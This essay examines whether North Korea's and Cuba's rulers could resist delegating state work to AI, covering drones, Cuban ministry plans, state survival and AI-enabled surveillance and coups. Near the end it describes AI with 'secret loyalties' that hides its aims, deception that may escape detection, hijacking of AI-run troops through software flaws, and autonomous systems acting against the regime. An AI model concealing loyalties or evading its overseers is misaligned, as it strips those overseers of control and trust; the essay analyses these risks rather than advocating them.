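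Kim Jong Un talks most about drones. According to The Standard's *Kim Jong Un urges drone dominance as North Korea fires missiles, rockets*, he ordered the mass production of suicide attack drones, small aircraft that crash into their targets and explode, in November 2024. State media said he watched tests of AI-equipped ones the following March, according to Sobhan (2025) in *Kim Jong Un oversees tests of AI suicide drones*. At an exhibition in October 2026, he called for "absolute superiority" in drone technology and said that AI in unmanned weapons should be a top priority. Dir.bg's *Ким Чен Ун ускорява разработването на бойни дронове и внедряването на ИИ* adds that he wants progress in this field to match that of the nuclear programme.

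Photographs from the October exhibition show a drone hitting a military vehicle on a hill and exploding. North Korea therefore has drones that can hit a stationary target, but the photographs can't show whether software or a soldier steered them. Gândul's *Schimbare majoră de strategie la Phenian* notes that some of the small drones seemed to trail a fibre-optic cable, an idea from the war in Ukraine. The cable lets a pilot control a drone where the enemy is jamming radio signals, so a drone that could find its own target would need it less. The same article says it is doubtful that North Korea can get enough advanced chips to build stealthy, AI-guided drones in quantity, and 38 North says some of the country's military AI is at an early stage.

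Kim has told his engineers to make drones that operate with a high degree of autonomy, though it is less clear what he has now. His order delegates some decisions to machines. The delegation is narrow, because an officer still decides whether to launch a drone that picks out a tank in its last few seconds of flight. But a ruler determined to keep every decision in human hands would not have given the order.

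### Cuba's vaccines and its late internet

Fidel Castro took a similar interest in biotechnology. In 1981 he sent a small group of scientists to Helsinki to learn how to make interferon, a protein that doctors then hoped would cure cancer. They were producing it in Havana within weeks. The Center for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology opened there in 1986, and the government kept paying for its laboratories through the worst years of the Special Period. Cuban scientists also developed an early vaccine against meningitis B.

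During the Covid pandemic, Cuba developed and approved three vaccines. Few countries of its size and income have developed even one. About nine in ten Cubans received a full course, and the developers reported that three doses of their main vaccines prevented about 92% of symptomatic cases. This claim has less outside confirmation than those for the main Western vaccines, because the World Health Organization had not approved any of the Cuban vaccines when it declared the emergency over in May 2023.

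Biotechnology suits a government like Cuba's. The state trains the scientists, owns the laboratories, sells the products abroad and gives the injections through its own clinics, so no private company gets rich. Vaccines also don't make it easier for people to organise protests.

The government was slow to allow internet access, however. Cuba connected to the internet in 1996, but ordinary Cubans couldn't sign a mobile phone contract in their own name until 2008. Public wireless hotspots opened in 2015, at about $2 an hour when a typical state salary was around $25 a month. Mobile data arrived in December 2018, much later than in most of Latin America. The state company ETECSA controls the network and blocks some independent news sites, including 14ymedio.

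Many Cubans found a way round this. Every week couriers sell copies of "the package", a collection of foreign films, series and phone apps that fills a large hard drive. The authorities mostly tolerate it, and its compilers leave out politics.

The American embargo partly explains the delay, since for years it kept Cuba from connecting to nearby undersea cables. But a cable from Venezuela reached the island in 2011, and the public got little benefit from it for several years. Foreign currency probably helped change the government's mind, since relatives abroad use it to pay for Cubans' phone credit. The government cut mobile access during the protests of July 2021, but only temporarily.

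Power cuts now take people offline without a government order. Radio 26's *Sin cobertura* quotes an ETECSA executive as saying that an average of 1,250 mobile base stations, 47.5% of the total, had recently been shutting down when the electricity failed. Their batteries should last three or four hours, but many no longer have time to recharge fully between cuts.

### Cuba's plan to put AI in its ministries

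Cuba's government has told every ministry to prepare for AI, and the Council of Ministers approved an AI strategy in May 2024. *Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence in Cuba* (2026), an entry in a database kept by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, says the strategy treats AI as necessary for development and lists farming, health, transport and public administration among its uses. According to the strategy, Cuba has few AI developers and few AI products of its own.

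In November 2026 the government went further, with a resolution on AI in public administration. 14ymedio's *Entre apagones y oficinas sin recursos* (2026) sets out the timetable. Ministries are to organise their data and train staff by the end of 2027, run pilot projects in 2028 and extend them in 2029 and 2030. They would start with tools such as virtual assistants for the public and predictive systems to help officials decide. Later tools would carry out tasks without continuous supervision and coordinate work between institutions. Ministries must also identify jobs that could become obsolete.

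On paper, Cuba plans to delegate decisions to AI as well as adopt it. The resolution requires human supervision of "critical" decisions but leaves other decisions open to software. It gives citizens a right to know when AI has been used in a decision about them, but no procedure for challenging the result. The communications ministry wrote the rules and will also check whether other ministries follow them.

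Cuba may already have begun delegating some work to AI. According to a page from its Ministry of Communications, developers showed Díaz-Canel how the justice ministry uses AI to issue legal certificates automatically. If the system works as described, it does a job that clerks used to do. Diario Las Américas' *Cuba recurre a la IA para gestionar los apagones* (2026) reports that the government also wants AI tools to distribute Havana's power cuts more evenly. That would be delegation if the software switched the circuits itself, but only adoption if an engineer reviewed the schedule. Either way, the tools could only share out the shortage. July was the worst month on record for Cuban electricity generation, and on most days more than 60% of the country was without power at the evening peak.

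The Cuban government is keener on AI that helps it watch people. Infobae's *Cuba impone una hoja de ruta para aplicar inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes a law passed in July that lets the interior ministry collect voice recordings and scans of people's faces and irises, linked to a digital identity. The government could use these databases to process pension claims faster, but also to identify people in videos of protests.

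Cuba has few resources for building AI. 14ymedio's *Para tener inteligencia artificial, primero hay que tener corriente eléctrica* cites a 2024 index that ranked it 15th in the region for AI, with 28 points out of 100. It also scored 28 on internet connections, where the regional average was 52. The University of Havana has made a language model called CecilIA, trained on 2.7 gigabytes of Cuban newspapers, laws, literature and speeches, according to CiberCuba's *Díaz-Canel visita la Universidad de La Habana para hablar de inteligencia artificial* (2026). That is roughly the text of a few thousand books, while commercial models are trained on trillions of words. The president's office acknowledged the country was "still far from what it needs". The November resolution assigns no money to close the gap.

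Foreign partners may help. Cuba agreed with Russia in 2025 to set up a joint AI laboratory. In July 2026 it became a founding member of a Chinese-led AI cooperation organisation, two days after its national grid had collapsed for the fifth time that year (CiberCuba, *Cuba, casi apagada y desconectada, se integra a Organización de Cooperación*, 2026). Such agreements are easy to sign, so they are better evidence of what the government wants than of what it can do. Omar Díaz, a Cuban software engineer in Berlin, told 14ymedio that Cuba would end up using models other people had already made public. The North Korean hacking group Kimsuky seems to be doing the same. Sanctions that can stop chip shipments are much less effective at keeping people from downloading public models.

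### Which technologies these rulers let in

The table sorts these technologies by their political effects. It also includes North Korea's ban on tunable radios because that is the clearest refusal in either country.

| Technology | Who gains most | Does it spread information among citizens? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea: nuclear weapons and missiles | Ruler and army | No | People |
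| North Korea: tunable radios (banned) | Listeners | Yes | People |
| North Korea: mobile phones | State and traders | Some, under surveillance | People |
| North Korea: AI for hackers and fake employees | State | No, the work is aimed abroad | People give the orders, AI does much of the work |
| North Korea: AI-equipped drones | Army | No | Unverified |
| Cuba: vaccines | Public and state | No | People |
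| Cuba: mobile internet | Public, and the state through fees | Yes | People |
| Cuba: AI in ministries (planned) | Officials | Little | People for critical decisions, software for some others |

The rulers have restricted technology that helps citizens learn from outsiders or from one another, and paid for technology that makes the state stronger or brings it foreign currency. Cost alone can't explain this pattern. North Korea has banned tunable radios, which cost a few dollars, for almost sixty years, yet it built an enormously expensive nuclear arsenal soon after a famine.

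Cuba's mobile internet fits less well, because the government allowed it even though it spreads information very effectively. Perhaps the government underestimated the danger in 2018. But it kept the network running after the 2021 protests, so it seems to weigh the political risk against the revenue, much as Acemoglu and Robinson's model would predict. North Korea made a similar trade-off with mobile phones but kept far more control over their use.

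The radio ban is the best evidence for the claim that rulers can refuse AI, since the regime has rejected a cheap and useful technology for decades and survived. But keeping out radios barely reduced North Korea's output and did not weaken its military. The ban also applied to what citizens listened to, whereas AI delegation concerns the work of the ruler's own officials and officers. For that work, the North Korean and Cuban governments have both wanted any tool that made the state more effective.

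No government has yet had long to refuse to delegate to AI, because systems that can do a large part of an official's job without constant help are very new. Neither North Korea nor Cuba could run many of them today. Cuba has scheduled its first pilot projects for 2028. If its ministries have delegated nothing by 2030, power cuts will be a more likely reason than a wish to keep officials in charge.

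## Is competition between states strong enough to force rulers to delegate to AI?

No ruler has yet had to compete for long against rivals that let AI run their ministries and armies. Whether a ruler could do so without also delegating to AI depends largely on what those rivals could do to his country, and how soon.

### Why a ruler who refuses might lose

Governments look after people partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a totalitarian ruler needs people to serve as police, and they can refuse orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) bases its hypothesis on this dependence. If AI systems did most of the work, a government could neglect its people with little harm to itself, much as governments that live on oil income already can. People would then lose influence even if no AI system tried to seize power.

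Kulveit and his co-authors expect competition between countries to push governments to delegate to AI. A country that relies on people for defence, economic development or regulation may fall behind one that gives AI systems more power. Moving early could bring a large military and economic advantage, so each government has a reason to hurry. They write that people who resist the pressure "will eventually be displaced by those who do not".

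They also describe two motives for delegating that have little to do with foreign rivals. AI administrators may be cheaper than human ones, and if the government can control them, they won't take bribes or build a following of their own. A ruler might delegate for these reasons even without a foreign threat, so weak competition between states would not refute the whole hypothesis.

"Displaced" could mean that an official loses his job to a colleague who uses AI, that a ruler loses power to a rival at home, or that a country loses territory and allies to another country. Kulveit and colleagues apply the idea to decision-makers at every level and don't estimate how quickly it would happen. Kim Jong Un decides whom to promote, so he could stop his officials from competing to use AI, but he can't stop other countries from using it.

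### The case for weak competition

North Korea and Cuba are good reasons to doubt that competition removes inefficient states. Central planning is much less effective than markets for running an economy, yet both governments have kept most of it for more than sixty years. Both countries have fallen far behind their neighbours, but the regimes are still in power. If a state can survive that much inefficiency, selection pressure on states looks weak, and a ruler who insisted on human officials might let the country fall similarly far behind and still stay in power.

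Autocracies in general have survived a smaller disadvantage. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) cites an estimate that becoming a democracy raises a country's output per person by about 20%. Democracies have also won an unusually large share of their wars, though perhaps because they choose them more carefully. Despite these advantages, 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2023. Von Knebel fears that AI could remove these advantages, and that competition would then start to favour dictatorships.

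Competition can spread a practice by elimination only if states disappear fairly often and those without the practice disappear more often than the rest. Both conditions can be checked against historical data on state deaths.

### How often states die

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal uses "state death" to mean that a state has formally lost control over its foreign policy to another state. In *The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal, 2022), she reports that a state disappeared every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, and that about a quarter of all states died violently in that period.

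The world then had roughly 65 states, about a third as many as now. One state death every three years therefore meant a risk of about 0.5% a year for each state, a tenth of the average autocratic regime's risk of falling since the Second World War. At that rate, a typical state had a 78% chance of lasting another 50 years, even when conquest was common.

Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found only a "tenuous" link between a state's power and its survival. Location mattered more. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were more likely to die because each rival feared that the other would take the buffer first. Poland's neighbours, for example, had divided it up completely by 1795. If state death depends largely on geography, conquest does little to spread efficient government. About half of the states that died violently after 1816 also later came back.

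Counting how many states are conquered understates the pressure to modernise, because a government can reform before it is conquered. After American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, reformers overthrew the old government and copied Western armies, factories and schools, and Japan kept its independence. Korea's rulers kept most foreigners out until Japan forced a treaty on them in 1876. Korea modernised later than Japan, which annexed it in 1910. But Korea also lay between China, Russia and Japan, so it would have been in danger however well its rulers had governed.

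### Why conquest became rare

Very few states have been destroyed by force since 1945. At the pre-1945 rate, about one of the world's 195 or so states would now disappear each year.

Fazal attributes the change largely to a norm against taking another state's territory by force. In her book *State Death*, she says the United States imposed it. The Americans helped write it into the United Nations Charter because they thought disputes over land caused most wars. Nuclear weapons also made the great powers more careful, and trade let countries get foreign resources without conquest.

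Secure borders can make bad government easier to sustain. Fazal cites the political scientist Boaz Atzili, who argues that secure borders free the leaders of weak states from defending their territory. Zaire's dictator, Mobutu Sese Seko, could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he did not need a strong army to keep his neighbours from annexing the country. Rebels backed by Rwanda and Uganda overthrew him in 1997, but Zaire's borders did not change.

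Mobutu's fall shows that the norm against taking territory does little to protect rulers themselves, because a foreign government can remove a ruler without taking any land. The Soviet Union installed a friendlier government in Hungary in 1956, and Vietnam did the same in Cambodia after invading in 1978.

Other researchers doubt that the norm did much to protect even borders. Dan Altman, a political scientist at Georgia State University, finds in *Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) that governments have kept seizing small pieces of territory, though they mostly avoid seizures that are likely to start a war. His 2026 book, *Taking Territory*, draws on 175 attempted conquests between 1918 and 2024, according to New Books Network's *Dan Altman, "Taking Territory"* (2026). If Altman is right, a backward country is safe only while other governments expect heavy losses from attacking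 it, which gives its ruler a stronger reason to keep up with military technology.

In *How States Die*, Lemke studies developing countries and unrecognised governments that control territory, such as Somaliland's. His chapter *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025) reports that state death became rarer after 1945 for the unrecognised governments but not for recognised developing states. Lemke also counts collapses such as Somalia's in 1991 as state deaths, so his result doesn't directly contradict Fazal's. But North Korea and Cuba are both recognised developing states, so his result is a reason not to attribute too much of their survival to the norm against conquest.

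*Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves* (Goettlich, 2025) questions the idea that conquest was normal in the nineteenth century. If empires often refrained from conquest then too, the contrast with the present is smaller than it seems.

### Nuclear North Korea and non-nuclear Venezuela

Nuclear deterrence protects North Korea even if other states ignore international norms. It prevents an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation, and it works even for a very poor country because the damage a warhead would do to Seoul doesn't depend on the income of the country that launched it.

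Nor does the retaliation have to be reliable. Suppose an attacker expects to destroy or intercept 95% of North Korea's roughly 50 warheads. If each warhead has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

The true figure may be lower because the chances aren't independent. A single weakness in the launchers or communications could disable many warheads at once. An attacker would have to be very sure of finding such a weakness, so AI that made warheads easier to find or intercept would matter a lot.

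Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses North Korea to show that a country's influence need not match the size of its economy. It puts North Korea's GDP at about a twentieth of South Korea's. The Bank of Korea's figures for 2025 imply a wider gap. The average South Korean has 28 times the income of the average North Korean, and the South has twice as many people, so the North's economy is about one fifty-fifth the size of the South's. Yet neither South Korea nor the United States has tried to remove Kim by force.

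Venezuela was almost certainly richer than North Korea, but it had no nuclear weapons. After American forces captured Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, Donald Trump said the United States would "run Venezuela", at least temporarily, according to Opinio Juris' *Welcome Back to the Rule of Guns and Lawyers* (2026). Venezuela kept its borders and most of its government, so this was not a state death in Fazal's formal sense, but the United States took control of its oil exports.

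Trump was also considering taking over Greenland. In WashU's *Why international law forbids forcible seizure of territory*, the law professor MJ Durkee calls the ban on seizing another country's territory "foundational". The UN Charter also forbids using force against a state's political independence. But the United States has been the main enforcer of these rules, and no other country could enforce them against it.

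Comparing Venezuela with North Korea can't isolate the effect of North Korea's warheads. Venezuela is close to the United States and has a lot of oil. North Korea borders China, which sent troops to save it in 1950 and still wants the regime to survive. North Korea also lasted 58 years before its first nuclear test, and for much of that time the main threat it posed was artillery in range of Seoul. Cuba has never had nuclear weapons of its own. In 1962 the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles it had placed there, and President Kennedy promised in return not to invade the island.

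Still, the contrast matters for whether rulers could refuse to delegate to AI, because few could copy North Korea when only nine countries have nuclear weapons. A ruler who falls behind without them depends on a protector, or on stronger countries deciding that he isn't worth the trouble.

### When competition does not decide the future

Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition has driven in a direction almost no one would have chosen. His example is farming, which produced more food from a piece of land than hunting and gathering did, so farmers' populations grew and they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced. Delegation to AI could spread in the same way if governments that dislike it keep losing out to governments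 that don't.

He describes three conditions that could prevent such an outcome. A world government could ban a practice everywhere. With strong multilateral coordination, separate states could agree to avoid it and keep to the agreement. With a strong defensive advantage, a state could be safe enough to ignore its rivals. Any one of these lets people choose, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

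Assadi turns this into a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

He doesn't recommend particular numbers. Someone who put the three probabilities at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would have to accept at least a 50% chance of an evolutionary future, assuming that humanity neither dies out nor loses control to AI first. To get that minimum below 5% without changing the first two numbers, they would have to be at least 93% sure of a strong defensive advantage. Being 64% sure of each of the three conditions would also be enough.

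The formula assumes that competition always wins when all three conditions are absent. North Korea and Cuba don't disprove this assumption, because although both have survived with inefficient economies and without a world government, both have had some protection of the kinds Assadi describes. North Korea comes closest to having a strong defensive advantage. It reached that position by competing very hard in one field, missiles and warheads, and may have to keep doing so.

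Cuba has relied more on the restraint of others, including Kennedy's promise not to invade and the norm against conquest. This restraint is a limited form of coordination. Governments agreed not to annex one another, which makes inefficiency less dangerous for a state. They did not agree to give up efficient practices, which stopping the spread of AI delegation would require. They have made a similar agreement before, to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

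Assadi's example of a defensive advantage is the Andamanese, hunter-gatherers on islands in the Indian Ocean. The sea kept them out of the competition over land until other people had ships that could reach them. Some still live by hunting and gathering, but the sea no longer protects them. Those on North Sentinel Island depend on the Indian government, which forbids outsiders to approach. Cuba similarly relied on the tolerance of the United States, which became less tolerant in 2026.

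Assadi also gives two reasons why competition may look weaker now than it will later. Most countries live well above subsistence, so they can afford wasteful policies. Technology has also changed so quickly that conditions shift before any set of institutions can drive out the others. If growth or technical change eventually slows, competition could begin to eliminate the weaker institutions. Farming took thousands of years to spread, so even the 78 years that North Korea's regime has lasted are weak evidence about the long run.

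### Would power pass to a few people or to no one?

Leaders might also avoid being forced to delegate by making a deal with one another. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes posted online, makes this case against Kulveit and his co-authors. It accepts that AI could leave most citizens powerless, because their work would be worthless to the state. But it argues that the people in charge would probably keep their power if AI systems were aligned, meaning that the systems reliably did what they wanted.

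The critic's argument depends on how few people would be involved. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments of the dominant countries. They could ask honest AI advisers where events were heading, and they would have a strong selfish reason to listen. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because anyone who cheats can expect to be punished later. The critic guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

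The notes also give a good reason why such a deal could fail. Each country might want its own AI to inspect the other's training data and code, to check that the other's AI would keep its promises. But neither country would admit an AI that might leak its secrets, and to rule that out, it would have to inspect that AI first.

Jan Kulveit replied in the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that this picture overstates how much leaders control. He argued that the person nominally in charge of a state or a large company is often closer to its servant, and that AI systems in government would be loyal to the institution. He gave the British monarchy as an example. In the thirteenth century the king had a lot of say over customs duties and could spend the money. The tax office still collects them in the king's name, but he now has almost no say. Kulveit also thought that if an American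 president tried to make the government's AI loyal to him personally, both the state and the citizens would fight it.

Another reader objected that British kings did not lose power peacefully. Charles I was executed after fighting a war against Parliament, and James II was overthrown. Later kings gave up power partly because they knew what had happened to these two. On this reading, the monarchy's decline looks more like a violent takeover followed by surrender than a gradual drift.

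Kim Jong Un fits the critic's description fairly well. He had his uncle executed and brought the army back under party control, so he hardly answers to either. But even he may be unable to open the economy if, as Andrei Lankov argues, doing so would bring down the regime. Cuba is closer to Kulveit's description. Miguel Díaz-Canel holds the top party and state posts, but the military is thought to hold the real power.

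In Cuba and Britain, however, other people hold the power that the nominal leader lacks, generals in Cuba and politicians in Britain. There is no clear historical case of power passing to an institution that no person controls, because every institution so far has needed people to run it. AI could remove that need, so past examples can't settle the dispute. If the critic is right and a few leaders do strike a bargain, the rulers of North Korea and Cuba would probably have to accept terms set by others.

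### What a ruler could keep

"Survival" can mean that a ruler keeps his office, keeps real control at home or keeps his country's influence abroad. The table adds two historical cases in which rulers kept some of these but not others. One is China's Qing dynasty, which lasted 70 years after losing the First Opium War to Britain in 1842.

| Case | Did the ruler or regime keep office? | Real control at home? | Did the country keep influence abroad? |
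|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Yes | Yes | Some, mainly through weapons |
| Cuba | Yes | Mostly, with less control over emigration and private trade | Much less than in the 1980s |
| Venezuela since January 2026 | Maduro no, most of his government yes | Partly, since Washington controls oil exports | Little |
| Qing China, 1842–1912 | Yes, until 1912 | Partly, since foreigners ran major ports and the customs service | Much less than before |
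| British monarchy since 1689 | Yes | No | Yes, and it grew for two centuries |

North Korea and Cuba are strong evidence that a regime can stay in power while its country falls far behind. They also show that it can keep most of its control at home, although both regimes and their rivals were using human officials and police.

North Korea and Cuba give much less support to the idea that a backward country can keep its influence. In the 1980s Cuba had tens of thousands of soldiers in Angola, armed by the Soviet Union, but now its ambassadors ask for tankers of oil. North Korea has about 0.3% of the world's people and produces about 0.03% of the world's output. It still worries larger countries because of its weapons, the field where its rulers refused to fall behind.

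Gradual disempowerment is largely about this loss of influence, which can happen without any state collapsing. Suppose that countries that delegate to AI start with half of the world's economy and grow by 5% a year, while countries that refuse start with the other half and grow by 2% (both rates are invented). The countries that refused would produce 19% of the world's output after 50 years and about 5% after 100, even if all of their regimes survived.

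## Would a ruler gain or lose power by delegating to AI?

Even a ruler with no foreign rivals would have a reason to hand work to AI, because the people who enforce his orders can refuse them. Romanian army units deserted Ceaușescu in 1989, and North Korean border guards took bribes after the famine. A machine that watches a border can't be bribed, but someone has to build, supply and repair it, and a ruler may find that person harder to control than the guards it replaced.

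### Guards who can't refuse

Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who therefore hold some power of their own. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that this could change if AI could do those jobs and a ruler could have it trained to obey only him. The paper calls such systems "singularly loyal". They would obey regardless of the things a colonel's loyalty depends on: his pay, his fears and what he expects other colonels to do.

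*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise argues that a dictator would no longer need a coalition if obedient AI did the state's main jobs.

Forethought has in mind AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as strategy and hacking, and robots that fully replace soldiers. It said in April 2025 that this would require capabilities far beyond what existed then, though many researchers thought such capabilities could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

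The survival budget gives a rough idea of what a ruler might save. In the invented example used earlier, 200,000 insiders at $5,000 each cost $1 billion a year, and coercion cost another $1 billion. Suppose that AI now directs the guards, watches the cameras and keeps the files, so that the ruler needs only 50,000 insiders and $400 million of human policing. He also has a new expense, A, which covers chips, electricity, repairs and the supplier's fee:

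R ≥ W × p + C + A

| Yearly cost (invented figures) | Human enforcers | AI enforcers | AI enforcers, after the supplier raises its price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments to insiders (W × p) | $1,000 million | $250 million | $250 million |
| Human coercion (C) | $1,000 million | $400 million | $400 million |
| AI system (A) | 0 | $300 million | $1,300 million |
| Total | $2,000 million | $950 million | $1,950 million |

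At the AI's original price, the ruler could lose a patron who supplied half his income and still be solvent. The price rise gives the supplier nearly all of his savings. The supplier might be able to charge even more, because he can't quickly rebuild a coalition from the 150,000 people he has dismissed.

Selectorate theory suggests that the insiders the ruler keeps would be more loyal, because he now picks 50,000 people instead of 200,000 from the same party of 2 million, which makes each easier to replace. His engineers would be in a much stronger position. If only 1,000 people in the country can run the system and he needs 500 of them, their loyalty norm is 0.5, so an engineer who helps a challenger has an even chance of keeping his place. The ruler would have fewer people to pay but might have to pay some of them a great deal.

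The transition to AI would also be dangerous for the ruler. A general who learns that a machine will take over his command in two years could stage a coup before then, while he still commands soldiers. A careful ruler would probably automate the secret police's paperwork first and the tank divisions last.

### What facial recognition did to unrest in China

The best evidence that AI helps autocrats control people comes from China. For *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database of world news. They also searched almost 3 million government contracts and found about 28,000 between facial-recognition companies and police or other security agencies.

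Police bought the technology in response to unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. This makes the effect of AI hard to measure, because the places with the most AI often also have the most protests.

The economists avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects how many people protest but doesn't depend on what the police have bought. They started with 18 measures, such as rain, thunder and visibility, and used a statistical procedure to choose the combinations that best predicted unrest, taking into account whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day. Then they tested whether good weather for protesting led to less unrest where the police already had more AI.

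An increase of one standard deviation in the police's stock of AI cut the effect of such weather by a quarter. A similar increase in AI and high-resolution cameras together cut it by about half. Cameras alone made no difference, so facial recognition software seems to have mattered. AI purchases by public bodies outside the security services, such as schools and hospitals, had no clear effect, which counts against the possibility that well-run places simply buy more technology and have fewer protests.

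Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and more of their recruits took desk jobs instead of going on patrol. This is a small-scale case of machines replacing enforcers, which the survival budget example assumes.

Although the weather is random, police purchases of AI are not, so police who buy it may also be improving in ways the economists couldn't see. In two of the four versions of the main test, the result falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. Their unrest data end before November 2022, when protests against Covid lockdowns broke out across the country despite the cameras.

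North Korea and Cuba would probably gain less than China from the same software. One municipal police department in China's Heilongjiang Province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people, more than the population of North Korea. The average Chinese prefecture bought about 2,100 surveillance cameras every quarter and had the electricity to run them, which Cuba often lacks.

Poor countries also gain less from saving labour. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) says AI dramatically reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance, but that saving matters most where wages are high. Forethought repeats a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and might one day cost less than $1. In North Korea, neighbourhood officials already watch every household, and the average income works out at about 65 cents an hour for a 2,000-hour year. Human guards would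 still be cheaper than robots, so Kim Jong Un would want robot guards for their obedience.

### Finding a face and finding a dissident

Facial recognition works best when the police already know whom they want. Finding unknown opponents in a whole population is much harder. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, the political scientists Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) imagine a system that scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. If it is right 99% of the time, it will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Police can raise the threshold for flagging someone, but then they will miss more real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argue that better AI can't remove it.

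Better AI could still flag far fewer innocent people. At 99.99% accuracy, the same scan would flag about 100, few enough for the police to question one by one. But a system might not stay that accurate, because people leave their phones at home or invent new slang once they know what it detects.

Threats work only if people who obey are reasonably safe, so false alarms can weaken them even under a regime that imprisons offenders' cousins and may not worry much about innocent suspects. If the 99% system scanned everyone weekly and its errors were independent, an innocent person would have a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The true figure would be lower, since software tends to repeat its mistakes about the same people.

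After the protests of 2022, Iran's government tried using AI street cameras to identify women who broke the headscarf law, but many women kept breaking it. In January 2026 millions of Iranians joined protests in all 31 provinces. Even with the cameras, Iran's rulers still depended on men willing to shoot, and the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias. Anastasopoulos and Lian say the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

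Censorship also still needs people. Chinese platforms turned to AI because human reviewers couldn't read everything a billion users posted. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a user of the messaging app WeChat whose joke about Xi Jinping and immortality vanished from his phone and never reached his colleague. Nathan Law, a former Hong Kong legislator and democracy activist, says software does the first scan and people make the final decision in unclear cases.

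Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, argues that repression itself makes the software worse. People who fear punishment don't write what they think, so a model has fewer examples of dissent to learn from. Yang tested this in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, using an AI experiment and Chinese censorship data. The software became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises, when a ruler would need it most. More data didn't easily fix the problem, though he found that the existence of freer countries could help. Law expects foreign posts to be only partly useful, because Chinese critics use coded language that rarely appears abroad.

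North Korea would have an extreme version of this problem, since its citizens can't post on the open internet. South Korean posts are in the same language, but they wouldn't contain whatever codes northerners use with one another.

It isn't clear that AI has made control cheaper overall. Law cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1,332 billion yuan on domestic security in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,190 billion. AI has improved a lot since then, but Chinese police were already buying it in bulk, and control was still very expensive.

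### Who else controls the machines?

A ruler who can't build advanced AI has to trust whoever builds it for him. Forethought warns of "secret loyalties", where a system appears to serve its owner but would follow someone else's orders when it mattered. Researchers have already built simple models that hide their aims until they get a chance to act on them. Forethought considered such deception easy to detect in 2025 but expects detection to become much harder, especially for inspectors whose own AI is weaker than the builder's. Forethought worries most about the heads of leading AI companies. North Korea and Cuba have no such companies, so any secret loyalty would probably be to a foreigner.

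Suppose Kim's guards ran on Chinese software. China wants a friendly state on its border, but it doesn't need Kim to run it. If China could choose whose orders the guards followed, it could replace him without sending soldiers. He might not find out whether China had that power until it used it.

A supplier can also exert leverage openly, by withholding spare parts or software updates. China is an obvious supplier for poor autocracies. The National Endowment for Democracy, an American body that funds democracy groups abroad, notes that low prices make Chinese technology attractive to governments with authoritarian leanings. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese facial-recognition firms became about three times as likely to start exporting after they won police contracts in places with recent unrest. Running a publicly available model on his own computers would make a ruler less dependent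 on a supplier, but he would still need chips and people who understood the model.

Some foreign influence is unplanned. Fortune (2026) describes an Oversight Board report that found American models sometimes applied authoritarian countries' political restrictions to users elsewhere. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) links such refusals to the kinds of information authoritarian governments restrict. A model with Chinese restrictions would avoid subjects that worry Beijing, which may not be the ones that worry Pyongyang or Havana.

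The danger is greatest if AI commands troops. A plotter normally has to recruit officers one at a time, and any of them might inform on him. But someone who found a flaw in the guards' software might simultaneously take over every unit that used it. He wouldn't need the whole army; Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when nobody else intervened.

A ruler could try to coup-proof his AI systems, as the Kims have coup-proofed their army, by buying from several suppliers and having the systems monitor one another. Forethought recommends that democracies use several suppliers, partly to stop one person from controlling too much of the army. A dictator who did the same would have to pay for several systems and give up some of the direct control that made AI attractive.

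*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, even if nobody plots against the ruler. In its account, autonomous systems may break the law or act against the regime, and citizens who lose their jobs to AI will be a further threat. It also argues that attempts to control such systems are futile. That is a strong claim to base a forecast on, but a ruler who doubts it may still hesitate to delegate, because even a small chance that AI guards will one day ignore him is a serious risk if he has no other guards.

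### An adviser with no career to protect

Dictators already get bad advice. A minister who brings bad news may lose his job or worse, so ministers learn to bring good news. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine* presents a model in which repression makes the advice worse. Repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but means he would suffer more if he lost power. Even a rational dictator therefore chooses advisers more for loyalty and less for competence, which can leave him badly misinformed and makes a serious mistake more likely.

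Censorship further limits what a ruler knows. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) notes that rulers of large states may need some uncensored information from institutions they don't control. AI could seem to solve this problem, since a program has no career or family to protect.

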